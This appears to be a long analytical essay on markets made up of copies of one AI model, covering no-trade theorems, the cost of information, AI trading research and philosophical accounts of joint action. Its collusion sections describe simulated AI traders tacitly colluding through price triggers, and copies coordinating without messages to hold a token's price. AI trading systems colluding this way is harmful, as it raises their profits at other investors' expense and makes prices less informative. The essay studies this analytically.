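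Even fully rational people might trade to find out how good they are at it. Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, modelled traders who accept an expected loss on their first trade because success would suggest that they have skill and should stay in the market. In their main example, about 36 percent of pairs with opposing signals trade. This motive would be weak among copies, because the expected profit from staying depends on being more skilled than the typical counterparty, and copies with equally good data are equally skilled.

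### Trade from limits on computation

Li and Deng argue in *Will AI Trade?* (2025) that identical agents might trade precisely because they are identical. In their model, two players each choose an endless sequence of moves in advance. A machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so every sequence ends in a repeating block. The length of this block measures the player's computing power, and players must use their full power. An outcome is stable if the most that either player could gain by switching sequences shrinks to zero as power grows without limit.

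Li and Deng illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which the first player scores a point when two coins match and the second scores when they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, every move in the first block meets every move in the second exactly once. The first player therefore cannot time its moves and in effect faces an opponent who shows tails two thirds of the time. Its best alternative is to always show tails, which would raise its average score from 1/2 to 2/3. With longer blocks, the players can make this possible gain as small as they like.

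If the blocks are equally long, the same moves are paired in every repetition. Whichever player is scoring half or less could then gain at least 1/2 by switching to a block that wins every round, so the players never settle. Even if players can use shorter blocks than they are capable of, one of them can always gain at least 1/3 in this game, whatever the two players' powers.

The game has little in common with a market. It has no asset, price or private signal, and Li and Deng use "trade" to mean a failure to reach a stable outcome. The players commit to a sequence at the start and never adjust, although Li and Deng describe this failure as persistent strategic adjustment. In the general version of their theorem, instability comes from a large common divisor of the two block lengths rather than equal power itself, so it also occurs when one player has exactly twice the other's power.

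Randomness would remove the problem in Matching Pennies, because two players who tossed fair coins would be in equilibrium immediately. Li and Deng reply that AI agents typically use pseudo-random numbers, which are determined by a fixed seed. But an opponent would have to know the seed to exploit this. The theorem shows that identical deterministic machines can synchronize in a way that slightly different ones avoid, but it is weak evidence that copies would trade assets.

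### A market without bets

The theorems rule out only bets based solely on private information, so rational copies that never bet could still have plenty to exchange. The no-trade theorem assumes that the initial allocation leaves no gains from exchange, but bad harvests, unexpected bills and new uses for tin all create such gains. A farmer's copy and a miller's copy can agree completely about next year's grain price and still sign a contract that fixes it, because the contract protects both owners from a price change. Differences in taste can also lead to trade, as in Anthropic's office sale.

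Prices can also move without any trade. Milgrom and Stokey proved that when markets reopen after private signals arrive, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades and the change in relative prices reveals everything the traders collectively know. If both copies in the example saw good news, the price would rise from 50 to about 84 without a sale. Each copy could then ignore its own signal, since the price change already includes it. A market of copies could therefore be informative even with little trading, and uninformative despite heavy trading if most of the volume came from sampling noise.

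The proof does not explain how the price reaches 84. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that Milgrom and Stokey assume traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so do not explain how prices form. The objection also applies to copies, because knowing how another copy thinks does not reveal what it has seen. Offers can reveal some of this information before any trade, as when the bid of 60 changed the seller's estimate in the two-copy example. The experiments of Galanis and of Hansen and Lee avoided the problem by having agents trade with a pricing program that accepts bets even when they are bad for it.

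Milgrom and Stokey asked why traders would gather information if they cannot profit from it, and called the question disturbing. The owner of a copy has to decide whether to pay for a crop report whose contents the other copies will infer from that copy's first bid. The usual answer in economics relies on noise traders, whose uninformative orders let a better-informed trader earn enough to pay for the research.

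## 1980: Who pays for information

In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz published *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a proof that addresses the puzzle of who would pay for the crop report. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, each of them could stop paying for research and rely on the price. But if they all stopped, the price would have nothing to reveal, and the first person to resume research would profit. Since neither situation can last, prices can reveal only part of any costly information, so that those who pay for it earn something back.

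### The cost of information and the accuracy of the price

The model has a safe asset that returns the money put into it and a risky asset that pays u. Anyone can learn one part of u, called θ, by paying c, but nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay are informed. Uninformed traders see only the price P, but they know from experience how prices and payoffs are usually related. All traders dislike risk to the same degree, a. An informed trader holds (θ − P)/(a × the variance of the unlearnable part), buying more when the price is further below θ and less when the risk is greater.

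The supply of the asset varies at random. If it were fixed, a high price could only mean good news, and uninformed traders could work out θ exactly from the price. With random supply, a high price may just mean that little of the asset is for sale. Many later models use noise traders for the same purpose. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents hypothesized by theorists.

Utility in this model is a negative number. Paying for information multiplies it by e^{ac}, which makes the trader worse off, and knowing θ multiplies it by a square root below one, which makes the trader better off. Informed and uninformed traders can exist side by side only if the two effects cancel:

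e^{ac} · √(Var(u|θ)/Var(u|P)) = 1

Var(u|θ) is the remaining variance of the payoff u for a trader who knows θ, and Var(u|P) is the remaining variance for a trader who knows only the price P. Rearranging the equation gives Var(u|P) = e^{2ac} · Var(u|θ). The table sets a, Var(u|θ) and the variance of θ to 1, and the standard deviation of supply per trader to 0.1.

| Cost of information c | Variance left by the price | Share of the variation in θ revealed | Traders who pay |
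|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.35 | 2 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 96% | 48% |
| below 0.005 | 1.01 | 99% | all |

Cheaper information therefore makes the price more accurate, but less noise does not. If the variation in supply halved, the share of traders who pay for information would also halve, and the two changes would exactly offset each other. As the noise approaches zero, so does the share of informed traders, and the price stays as informative as before. With no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium if information is cheap enough for someone to want it.

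Trade also dwindles when nearly everyone is informed, because traders with the same information have no differences of belief to trade on. This resembles the no-trade results, but here beliefs converge because information has become cheap.

*The Value of Information* (2026) notes that in a standard family of models, informed traders' gains come entirely from noise traders' losses, even when several informed traders have overlapping signals. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) suggests that information may be profitable even without noise traders. In its model, unlike Grossman and Stiglitz's, traders' willingness to take risks depends on their wealth, and as a result prices reveal only part of what traders know even when there is no noise.

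A third escape comes from limits on learning. In *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026), all traders use the same simple algorithm. It looks at the asset's value, the trader's private signal and the price, and keeps only the two strongest of the three links between them. If the price became very informative, the algorithm would link both signal and value to the price and drop the link between signal and value. Traders would then ignore their signals, and the price would have nothing to reveal. The market can therefore settle only where some traders still use their own signals. In an example with five groups of traders, the price accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in the asset's value when supply noise is small. It would account for 83 percent if it revealed every signal, and reducing the noise further does not close the gap.

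This result depends on identical traders choosing differently between two equally good simplifications. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the traders could do so because they have different data. Copies of a model trained once, on one data set, would probably all choose the same simplification.

### When everyone holds the same cheap model

Investors had reasons to buy the same information long before AI. Veldkamp (2005), in *Information Markets and the Comovement of Asset Prices*, pointed out that producing information has a high fixed cost, so competitive sellers charge less for what many people want. Investors then buy the popular information because it is cheap, so the prices of different assets move together. AI models have similar costs. Training one is very expensive, but Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, puts the cost of each further query close to zero.

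Grossman and Stiglitz's model fits this case well because all informed traders see the same θ, and a footnote allows θ to be a measurement of u with error. θ can therefore stand for the estimate that every copy of an AI model computes from the public record. As the AI model gets cheaper, the price comes to reveal that estimate almost completely, including its shared error. That error is part of Var(u|θ), which doesn't change as c falls. In the table, a price that leaves a variance of 1.04 is very close to the AI model's estimate but may still be far from the truth.

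Repeating the model's analysis of public data would then earn almost nothing. Research can still pay if it finds a fact missing from the public record or a mistake in the model's analysis of that record. Simonian's examples of knowledge that language models cannot easily access include private data, business relationships, long experience and the terms of complicated private loans.

Simonian also argues that the cost of information has moved from finding patterns to checking that they are real. If someone tests 10,000 useless signals at the usual 5 percent level, about 500 will look significant by chance. Analysts working separately might mistake different ones for real patterns, while copies of one model given the same data would tend to make the same mistakes and push prices in the same direction.

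### Who gets paid to find the error

Suppose an asset is worth 100 on the best available evidence, and its payoff varies around that with a variance of 1. A hundred traders each misjudge the value by about 1. Their errors are independent if they are people and identical if they are copies of one AI model. The traders are equally cautious, do not revise their estimates when they see the price, and have no other reason to trade, so the price is close to the average of their estimates. One outsider has paid to learn the right value and trades by Grossman and Stiglitz's rule.

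| Copies among the 100 traders | Typical price error | Outsider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The outsider earns about a hundred times as much from 100 copies as from 100 people, even though each copy is as accurate as each person. Profit rises with the square of the price error because a larger error both increases the profit on each unit and makes a larger position worthwhile.

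By the condition above, research that costs 0.2 is profitable once the price leaves a variance of 1.49, which happens here when about 71 of the 100 traders are copies. If the research costs 0.02, about 19 copies are enough. With fewer copies, looking for the error isn't profitable, so the error stays in the price.

Once the research is profitable, more outsiders should enter. In a market of 100 copies, each new outsider moves the price closer to 100 and reduces what the next one can earn. If the research costs 0.2, about 42 would enter, and the price error would fall from 1 to 0.7. If it costs 0.02, nearly 400 would enter, and the error would fall to 0.2. Competition among outsiders can therefore restore most of the accuracy if the error is cheap to detect, such as when an official figure plainly contradicts the model.

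This assumes that all the outsiders have enough money. If only 10 could afford a position as large as a copy's, the error would still be about 0.91. A single very rich outsider would also leave much of the error in place. Suppose this outsider does not mind risk and faces 100 copies that overvalue the asset by 1. Each unit sold lowers the price of every unit by 0.01, so the outsider profits most by selling 50 units, which earns 25 and removes only half the error. With 1,000 copies, the outsider would sell 500 units and earn 250, again removing half the error. Removing the rest takes several well-funded outsiders who compete.

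The shortage of capital becomes a bigger problem the longer an outsider has to wait for the asset to pay out. An outsider who sells at 101 loses money if a misleading press release then persuades every copy that the asset is worth 103, and may have to buy back before the payout. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 study of such limits on arbitrage (trading against a mispricing). The outsider also has to be sure that the error exists. Simonian observes that a developer may replace a language model before anyone has collected enough data to test a signal based on it, and an outsider betting against the model's mistakes has the same problem.

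If the copies treated the outsider's selling as evidence, correcting the price would take much less capital, but the outsider would earn less for finding the error. The copies in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly ignored the information in other traders' orders, so an outsider facing similar copies would have to move the price with its own capital.

### More analysis and fewer new facts

Grossman and Stiglitz's traders can buy only one kind of information, while *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) distinguishes two. Every investor has access to the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators, and each also has a private clue, such as a supplier's remark about strong orders. More capable AI extracts more from the public record but does not improve the private clues.

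An investor trades more strongly on a clue when it changes the forecast more and when the forecast is less uncertain. Better AI reduces both the clue's effect on the forecast and the remaining uncertainty. If the AI can already predict high sales from the public record, the supplier's remark adds less, so the investor responds to it less. Lower uncertainty has the opposite effect because it encourages larger positions. Shimao proved that the clue's smaller effect on the forecast outweighs the lower uncertainty when the AI is first deployed, if the clues concern the same quantity that drives the payoff and certain assumptions about forecasting hold. In a calculated example, the weight on the clue fell from 0.197 to 0.125 for investors who upgraded. Their trading response, which also reflects their lower uncertainty, fell from 0.53 to 0.42.

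The price then contains less private information. Shimao measured how clearly private news could be distinguished from random trading in the price. This precision fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when a group of 55 percent of investors upgraded its AI, and to 2.07 after all investors refitted their forecasts to the new prices. In one example, much of the further loss came from investors who kept their old AI but retrained it on prices that other investors' AI had changed.

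The same trades pass on the results of the AI's analysis. The information gained from seeing the price rose by about 36 percent for an observer who could do only simple analysis, but fell by about 13 percent for one who could already do the advanced analysis.

These figures come from exact calculations in which investors forecast as well as their tools allow. Shimao also tested the pattern with imperfect learning, in markets where neural networks learned from past data and then traded. The small network had 200 adjustable parameters and the large one had 4,260. Depending on the market, none, half or all of the main group of investors used the large network. The networks retrained six times on the prices they had helped to produce.

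| Share of the group using the large network | Error reduction from seeing the price, small network | Error reduction from seeing the price, large network | Benefit of upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0480 | 0.0321 | 0.0213 |
| 50% | 0.0514 | 0.0308 | 0.0160 |
| 100% | 0.0539 | 0.0299 | 0.0119 |

The price became 12.4 percent more useful for predicting dividends with the small network and 6.8 percent less useful with the large one. The benefit of upgrading, measured as the guaranteed payment an investor would value equally, fell by 44 percent. Upgrading still helped at every level of adoption, but this measure leaves out the cost of computing. The changes went in the same direction in all three training runs, but three is a small number, and the networks are tiny compared with a language model.

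Two further tests used real companies. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings results, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecast error by 0.60 percent and a richer model's by 0.14 percent. Shimao also gave two language models the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. With past market returns available, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6 percent less than the older GPT-5.2 did. This result fits the theory, but the test measured forecasts in 50 cases and involved no trading.

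In Shimao's exact calculations, private information is lost even though every forecast is as good as it can be, so the loss does not depend on a shared mistake. In a market of copies, such a mistake would add to the loss. The investors also receive their clues for free, so the experiment does not show how many would still pay to collect them. An investor who expects to trade less on a supplier's remark may not bother to visit the supplier.

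### If the profits disappear

Meng and Chen reach a harsher conclusion about the returns to AI. They model trading signals, which are patterns that help predict prices and that fade as traders exploit them. The half-life of a signal, the time it takes to lose half its strength, is

half-life = ln 2/(natural rate of decay + decay added by AI trading)

A natural decay rate of 0.012 a month gives a half-life of about 58 months. Meng and Chen estimate that the half-life is 18 months at current levels of AI use, which implies that AI trading causes more than two thirds of the decay. When every investor uses AI, the net excess return from it is zero. Shimao's upgrade, by contrast, keeps more than half its value even when the whole group has adopted it. This is partly because the larger network still extracts information that the price does not fully reveal, and partly because Shimao does not deduct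 the upgrade's cost.

Meng and Chen's evidence comes from simulations calibrated to market data, so the 18 months follows from their assumptions and was not measured. Their figure for current AI use counts institutions that use any kind of AI to produce forecasts, a much broader group than those using copies of one model.

Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, are more optimistic about the effects of cheap AI. Neural networks can approximate almost any relationship between information and payoffs. They argue that, with enough data and successful training, AI traders should eventually find every profitable pattern, and prices should approach what they call "asymptotic-AI-efficiency", where not even an AI model can find a profitable strategy. Traders would then compete on how quickly they take in new information. Barucca and Morone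 do not test this argument with an experiment, and they accept that training may fail, data may run short, and markets may grow more complex faster than AI can adapt.

A price can meet this standard and still be wrong, because copies that share an error see no profit in betting against it. Prices can also stay wrong in Meng and Chen's model, where each AI investor's signal contains some noise common to all AI systems. This noise can enter the price and remain there after the investors' profits have gone. Meng and Chen nevertheless describe the final stage as an efficient but fragile market.

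Real funds have not reached that stage, since the hedge funds in Sheng and colleagues' data were still profiting from generative AI. Meng and Chen also predict that the returns of funds using AI will become more alike. Chen, Sialm and Xu did not find this among AI hedge funds, but it could still happen among funds that all rent one model.

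## 1983 to 2011: Acting alike and acting together

If funds that rent the same AI model sell the same shares at the same moment, other traders may wrongly suspect a plan. Between 1983 and 2011, philosophers proposed several accounts of the difference between people who merely do the same thing and people who do it together. The difference matters in a market of copies because cutting off communication could break up a conspiracy but would not remove a tendency that every copy got from training.

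### Common causes

According to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common-cause principle, published in 1956, if two events happen together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other, some earlier event causes both. Once we know whether the earlier event occurred, learning whether one of the later events occurred doesn't help us predict the other. Reichenbach called this screening off.

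His example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The food is tainted 10 percent of the time. Each actor has an 80 percent chance of falling ill if it is tainted and 10 percent if it is not, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 3 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent. When the food is tainted, both are ill 64 percent of the time, which is 80 percent of 80 percent, so their illnesses are independent on those nights.

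For copies of an AI model, the weights and the news correspond to the food. Suppose all copies read the same announcements, and training has made the model 80 percent likely to buy after half of them and 20 percent likely to buy after the rest. Each copy then buys half the time overall. Two unrelated traders who each bought half the time would both buy after 25 percent of announcements, but two copies both buy after 34 percent. Each copy makes its own random draw, so for any given announcement their orders are independent. The weights and the text explain all of the matching, and no order causes another.

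Even given the model the copies run, their orders are not independent, because the news is also a common cause. Orders can also influence later orders by moving the price, so the example strictly applies only to orders placed before any copy sees the others' effect on the price.

A single simultaneous sale is weak evidence of a common cause. Even when both actors are ill, there is a 12 percent chance that the food was fine. Long trends can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elliott Sober's observation that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, with no apparent connection. Two traders who both bought more and more shares over a long boom might also be unconnected.

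### Hofstadter's identical reasoners

Traders who know they think alike can use that knowledge to decide what to do. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). In the dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors are worse off than two cooperators.

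Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, all rational players must reach the same one, just as schoolchildren in distant counties all get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate. He called players who reason this way, and count on one another to do so, superrational.

Superrational players make the same choice because they follow the same reasoning, which is a common cause. The argument does not require any choice to influence another. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her estimate of the other children's answers, but not the answers themselves.

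Hofstadter invited twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with each person's choice counting against all nineteen others. They would have earned $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Most of the cooperators had reasons other than expecting everyone to choose the same way. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

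Copies of one model fit Hofstadter's premise better than his friends did, and they do not have to be rational to do so. If one copy answers 49, the others probably will too. Cooperating can also be the better choice when the copies do not match perfectly. Suppose a copy believes that, whichever option it chooses, the other copy will choose the same with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

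Anyone who agrees with Nagel will reject this calculation, because it treats one's own choice as evidence about choices one cannot influence. If training produced a model that reasons as Nagel does, every copy would defect. Different prompts can also put copies in different positions, so that what is best for one is not best for another.

Hofstadter wrote that players who follow the same logic are "in cahoots" whether they like it or not, though they don't need the understanding that people in cahoots normally have with each other.

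### What acting together requires

In 1990 the philosopher John Searle compared two groups of people running to a shelter in a park. The first are picnickers caught in the rain, and the second are dancers performing a piece that ends at the shelter. Their movements could be identical, but only the dancers are doing something together, so Searle concluded that the difference lies in their intentions.

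Another of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is a graduating class at a business school who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to do their part in helping humanity by pursuing selfish interests. They all act alike and believe that their efforts will add up to something good, but they are not cooperating. Copies that trade for their owners' profit are not cooperating either, even if each expects the trading to make the price more accurate.

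Searle concluded that joint action requires a special kind of intention, of the form "we are doing this", that cannot be built out of individual intentions. A person could have such an intention without a real partner, for example when pushing a stalled car with a hallucinated helper. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, objected that such intentions could match by accident. He imagined three inmates of separate institutions who each dream that an angel has told them to help unknown partners blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. By coincidence, all three set off their explosives on the same afternoon. Each meant to act with others, but they did not intentionally destroy the bridge together.

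A firm could write "you are selling together with the other copies" into a hundred prompts, which would make the copies somewhat like the inmates. The match would be no accident, since one firm wrote all the prompts, but the copies would still not have interacted with each other. Ludwig also agrees with Searle that every mental state is either conscious or a disposition to produce conscious states. On that view, copies without consciousness have no intentions. Other accounts can be applied more loosely, by treating the plan that guides a copy's orders as its intention.

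Margaret Gilbert based her account of acting together on what the participants owe each other. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explained this by a joint commitment, which begins only when everyone has openly expressed readiness for it and ends only when everyone agrees. Copies that happen to sell at the same moment have expressed nothing to each other, and any of them can stop without the others' consent.

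Many philosophers think Gilbert's rule against leaving without consent is too strong. Michael Bratman also denied that acting together always creates obligations. In his view, if two people raid a village together and one is lazy, the other has no right to demand more effort. Gilbert replied that the lazy raider does have an obligation, but not a moral one. Even a weaker commitment that either party could leave at will would have to be a commitment to someone, and the copies have no such commitment.

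Bratman explained shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions and plans. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, partly because of the other's intention, each intends that their detailed plans mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed, and they respond to each other as they work. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple, and neither is willing to adjust, they do not meet the condition about meshing plans. Bratman offered such conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, according to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, so people who fail to meet them may still share one.

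Copies that sell at the same moment fall well short of these conditions. Each would like to sell before the price drops, and they cannot all be first, so their plans do not mesh. Bratman allowed for "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people agree on their roles and then carry them out without further interaction. The copies' training does not qualify, because the developer ran it and the individual copies did not yet exist to agree on anything.

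Bratman also limited his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) gave the example of two people singing a duet, as opposed to an orchestra with a conductor. A hundred copies that take instructions from one firm are more like the orchestra.

### Tests that tell them apart

An experimenter can make one copy buy when it would have sold and see whether the others adjust. Picnickers running for shelter keep going if one of them stops, whereas a duet singer adapts when the partner slows down. In a market, the changed order also moves the price, which any trader might react to, so the experimenter should compare the copies' reaction with their reaction to an outsider's order of the same size. If the two reactions are the same, the copies are responding to the price and not to one another. A lack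 of reaction does not rule out joint action, because dancers with a fixed routine may carry on when one of them stumbles.

To test whether shared weights are the common cause of matching orders, researchers can switch every copy to a new model while keeping the prompts and prices the same. If the orders all change in the same direction, the weights caused the matching. Li and Bandyopadhyay came close to this test when their Mistral copies only bought and their Qwen copies only sold after the same announcement, although earlier trading had differed too. Conspirators who shared weights might also all change their orders, so it helps to replace the weights of just one copy. If the copies were merely alike, the others should keep trading as before, apart from any reaction to the price.

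Gilbert's account suggests asking whether anyone is entitled to complain when a copy departs from the pattern. Suppose 99 copies sell and one holds. The owner of the copy that held may complain if its instructions were to sell. The other owners have no grounds to complain, and probably got a slightly better price because one copy stayed out. An experiment would have to look for earlier messages or instructions that created an understanding. Protests from the copies would not settle the question, since a language model can write an indignant message whether or not anyone has broken a promise.

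Two kinds of simulated cartel show what the first test can detect. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several informed traders traded alongside noise traders. The informed traders all learned by trial and error, using the same simple algorithm with the same settings. They never communicated, yet they learned to trade cautiously on their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative. They did this in two ways, depending on the market.

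One way was a price-trigger strategy. Traders limited their trading as long as the price stayed near the level that this restraint would produce. When the price moved far from that level, they switched to aggressive trading, which cut everyone's profits. The threat of this switch deterred them from trading aggressively in the first place.

The other way was a learning bias that they all shared, which made every trader too cautious. Aggressive strategies have more variable payoffs because they depend more on what the noise traders happen to do. After heavy losses from bad luck, the algorithm tended to drop such a strategy, so it never gathered the experience that would have corrected its low estimate of the payoff. After good luck it kept using the strategy, and the luck averaged out.

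| | Price-trigger strategy | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | little noise trading and inefficient prices | much noise trading or efficient prices |
| Effect of less noise trading | more collusion | less collusion |
| Importance of future profits to the traders | large | small |
| Who mainly pays | investors who ignore information about value | noise traders |

If an experimenter forced one trader to trade aggressively enough to move the price, the traders with price triggers should retaliate. Those with the learning bias should carry on much as before, because their caution was not a response to their rivals. Changing the algorithm to retry abandoned strategies should weaken the bias in all of them at once.

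Retaliation shows that traders respond to each other's effect on the price, but not that they share an intention. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, discuss two rivals for a resource, one of whom always demands all of it while the other always backs down. Each makes the best choice given what the other will do, but nobody would call this a joint action. The price-trigger traders are similar. Their retaliation differs from Sue's rebuke because no trader had promised restraint.

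Dou and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept. The traders all used the same learning algorithm, but each learned from its own experience rather than starting as a copy of one trained model. They based their decisions only on recent prices and values, while language models can also reason explicitly about who else is trading.

### Copies that count on being copies

Suppose two copies know that they run the same model, and each holds a large amount of a thinly traded token. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which selling slowly is cooperating and selling quickly is defecting. Each copy reasons that the other will make the same choice it does, so both sell slowly and the price holds up, although they have exchanged no messages. Do they share an intention to support the price?

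There is a good case that they do. Each wants an outcome that requires both of them, each relies on the other, and each knows this. The philosopher David Velleman raised one obstacle to shared intention, which is that people can intend only what they can settle, and I cannot settle what you will do. Bratman's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that a reasonable prediction is enough. Someone can intend to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon if sunshine is likely, and can intend that "we" do something if the other person is likely to play their part. Copies may be able to predict each other much better than friends can.

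Gold and Sugden's theory also allows a collective intention without messages. In their example, a game called Hi-Lo, two players each get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses "high", including 54 of 56 students in one experiment. Standard game theory cannot show that this is the rational choice, because "high" is best only for a player who expects the other to choose it. A player can choose "high" by guessing what the other will do and asking "What should I do?", or by asking "What should we do?" and doing their part. Gold and Sugden count only the second player's intention as collective, although both players behave the same way. Copies that asked the second question, and knew that the others did too, would therefore have a collective intention.

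Hofstadter's reasoning does not meet this standard. His superrational player cooperates because, given that everyone will choose alike, cooperating pays $57 and defecting pays only $19. A copy that reasons this way treats its own decision as evidence of the other's decision, not as a cause of it. It has made no commitment, so if it learned that the other trader ran a different model, it could rush to sell without letting anyone down.

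Velleman's point can also be used to argue against a joint intention. People who act together each have a say in what they do, but if one copy's decision settled what both would do, the other would have no separate say. The pair might then be better described as one agent acting in two places, depending on what makes a group an agent.

Copies therefore do not share an intention merely because each relies on the other to make the same choice. They would also have to adopt a common aim and work out their own parts from it, and copies that serve competing owners have little reason to do so. Their written reasoning might show whether they had, although language models do not always write down what drives their choices. Bratman's idea that partners help each other when something goes wrong suggests a better test. Suppose one owner needs cash and orders an immediate sale, and the other owner's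 copy finds out. If the second copy had only been predicting the first, it should rush to sell as well. If they shared an intention, it should be willing to hold back so that the first copy gets a better price.

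## 1987 to 2010: Crashes among traders with one strategy

A trader who has to sell lowers the price for everyone else who holds the same asset, even if they have had no contact with each other. A crowded trade is a position held by many traders who would all want to exit at the same time. Crowded trades contributed to crashes in 1987, 1998 and 2007, and in 2010 a single large sale caused a brief crash among traders who all kept their holdings small. None of these traders was a language model, but many followed the same formula or very similar ones, so these crashes are the closest thing to historical evidence about markets made up of copies of one model.

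### How borrowing forces sales

Suppose a fund has 100 of its own money and borrows another 300, so it holds assets worth 400, or four times its capital. The assets then lose 5 percent, or 20. The fund still owes 300, so its capital falls to 80, and its remaining assets of 380 are now 4.75 times its capital. If its lender or its own rules allow only four times, it can hold no more than 320 and has to sell 60. In general, the fund must sell

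original assets × percentage loss × (leverage − 1)

where leverage is the ratio of assets to capital. A fund with no debt has a leverage of 1 and does not have to sell anything. At a leverage of 8, the same loss on the same assets would force a sale of 140.

Ten funds with the same holdings would sell a total of 600 into the same market. Suppose every 100 sold lowers the price by 0.5 percent, and the funds complete their sales at the price before the drop. The price then falls by 3 percent, which costs each fund another 9.6 and forces it to sell 28.8 more. Those sales lower the price again, and the cycle repeats with smaller sales each round. Each fund ends with 64 of its original 100, compared with 79 for a fund alone in this position. If every 100 sold lowered the price by 1 percent instead, each of the ten would end with 33.

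All ten funds could be right that the assets were still worth the old price, and they would have to sell anyway.

### October 1987: Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses. Investors used a computer model to decide how much to move from shares into cash as the market fell, and back into shares as it rose. Most portfolio insurers traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, an investor following a typical model would sell more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Insured investors therefore had to sell into a falling market even if they had borrowed nothing.

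By October 1987 the strategy covered $60 to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. It had also helped push the market up, because pension funds that thought they could sell quickly were willing to hold more shares.

Two pieces of news started the decline on Wednesday, October 14. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of a House committee filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see how far behind the insurers were, and some sold ahead of them.

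On Monday, October 19, the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40 percent of the day's futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange. One institution also sold shares directly, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent that day, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of 1929. Since the previous Tuesday, US shares had lost about $1 trillion, although only 3 percent had changed hands.

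Prices rose sharply on Tuesday morning, after the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with money. Then the insurers resumed selling, and futures fell 27 percent in just over two hours. At 12:15 the futures exchange suspended trading, which stopped most of the insurers from selling, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. It began to fall again when futures reopened. The market finally turned because a series of large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow ended the day up 102 points, a record gain at the time.

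The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had assumed it could sell quickly at close to the current price, which was reasonable for one insurer in a calm market but impossible for all of them at once. Under their models, the insurers together needed to sell $20 to $30 billion within a few days.

Others doubted that portfolio insurance deserved so much of the blame. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, attributed the crash to a combination of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors. *October 19* (1988), a bibliography by Grundfest, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covered the competing explanations.

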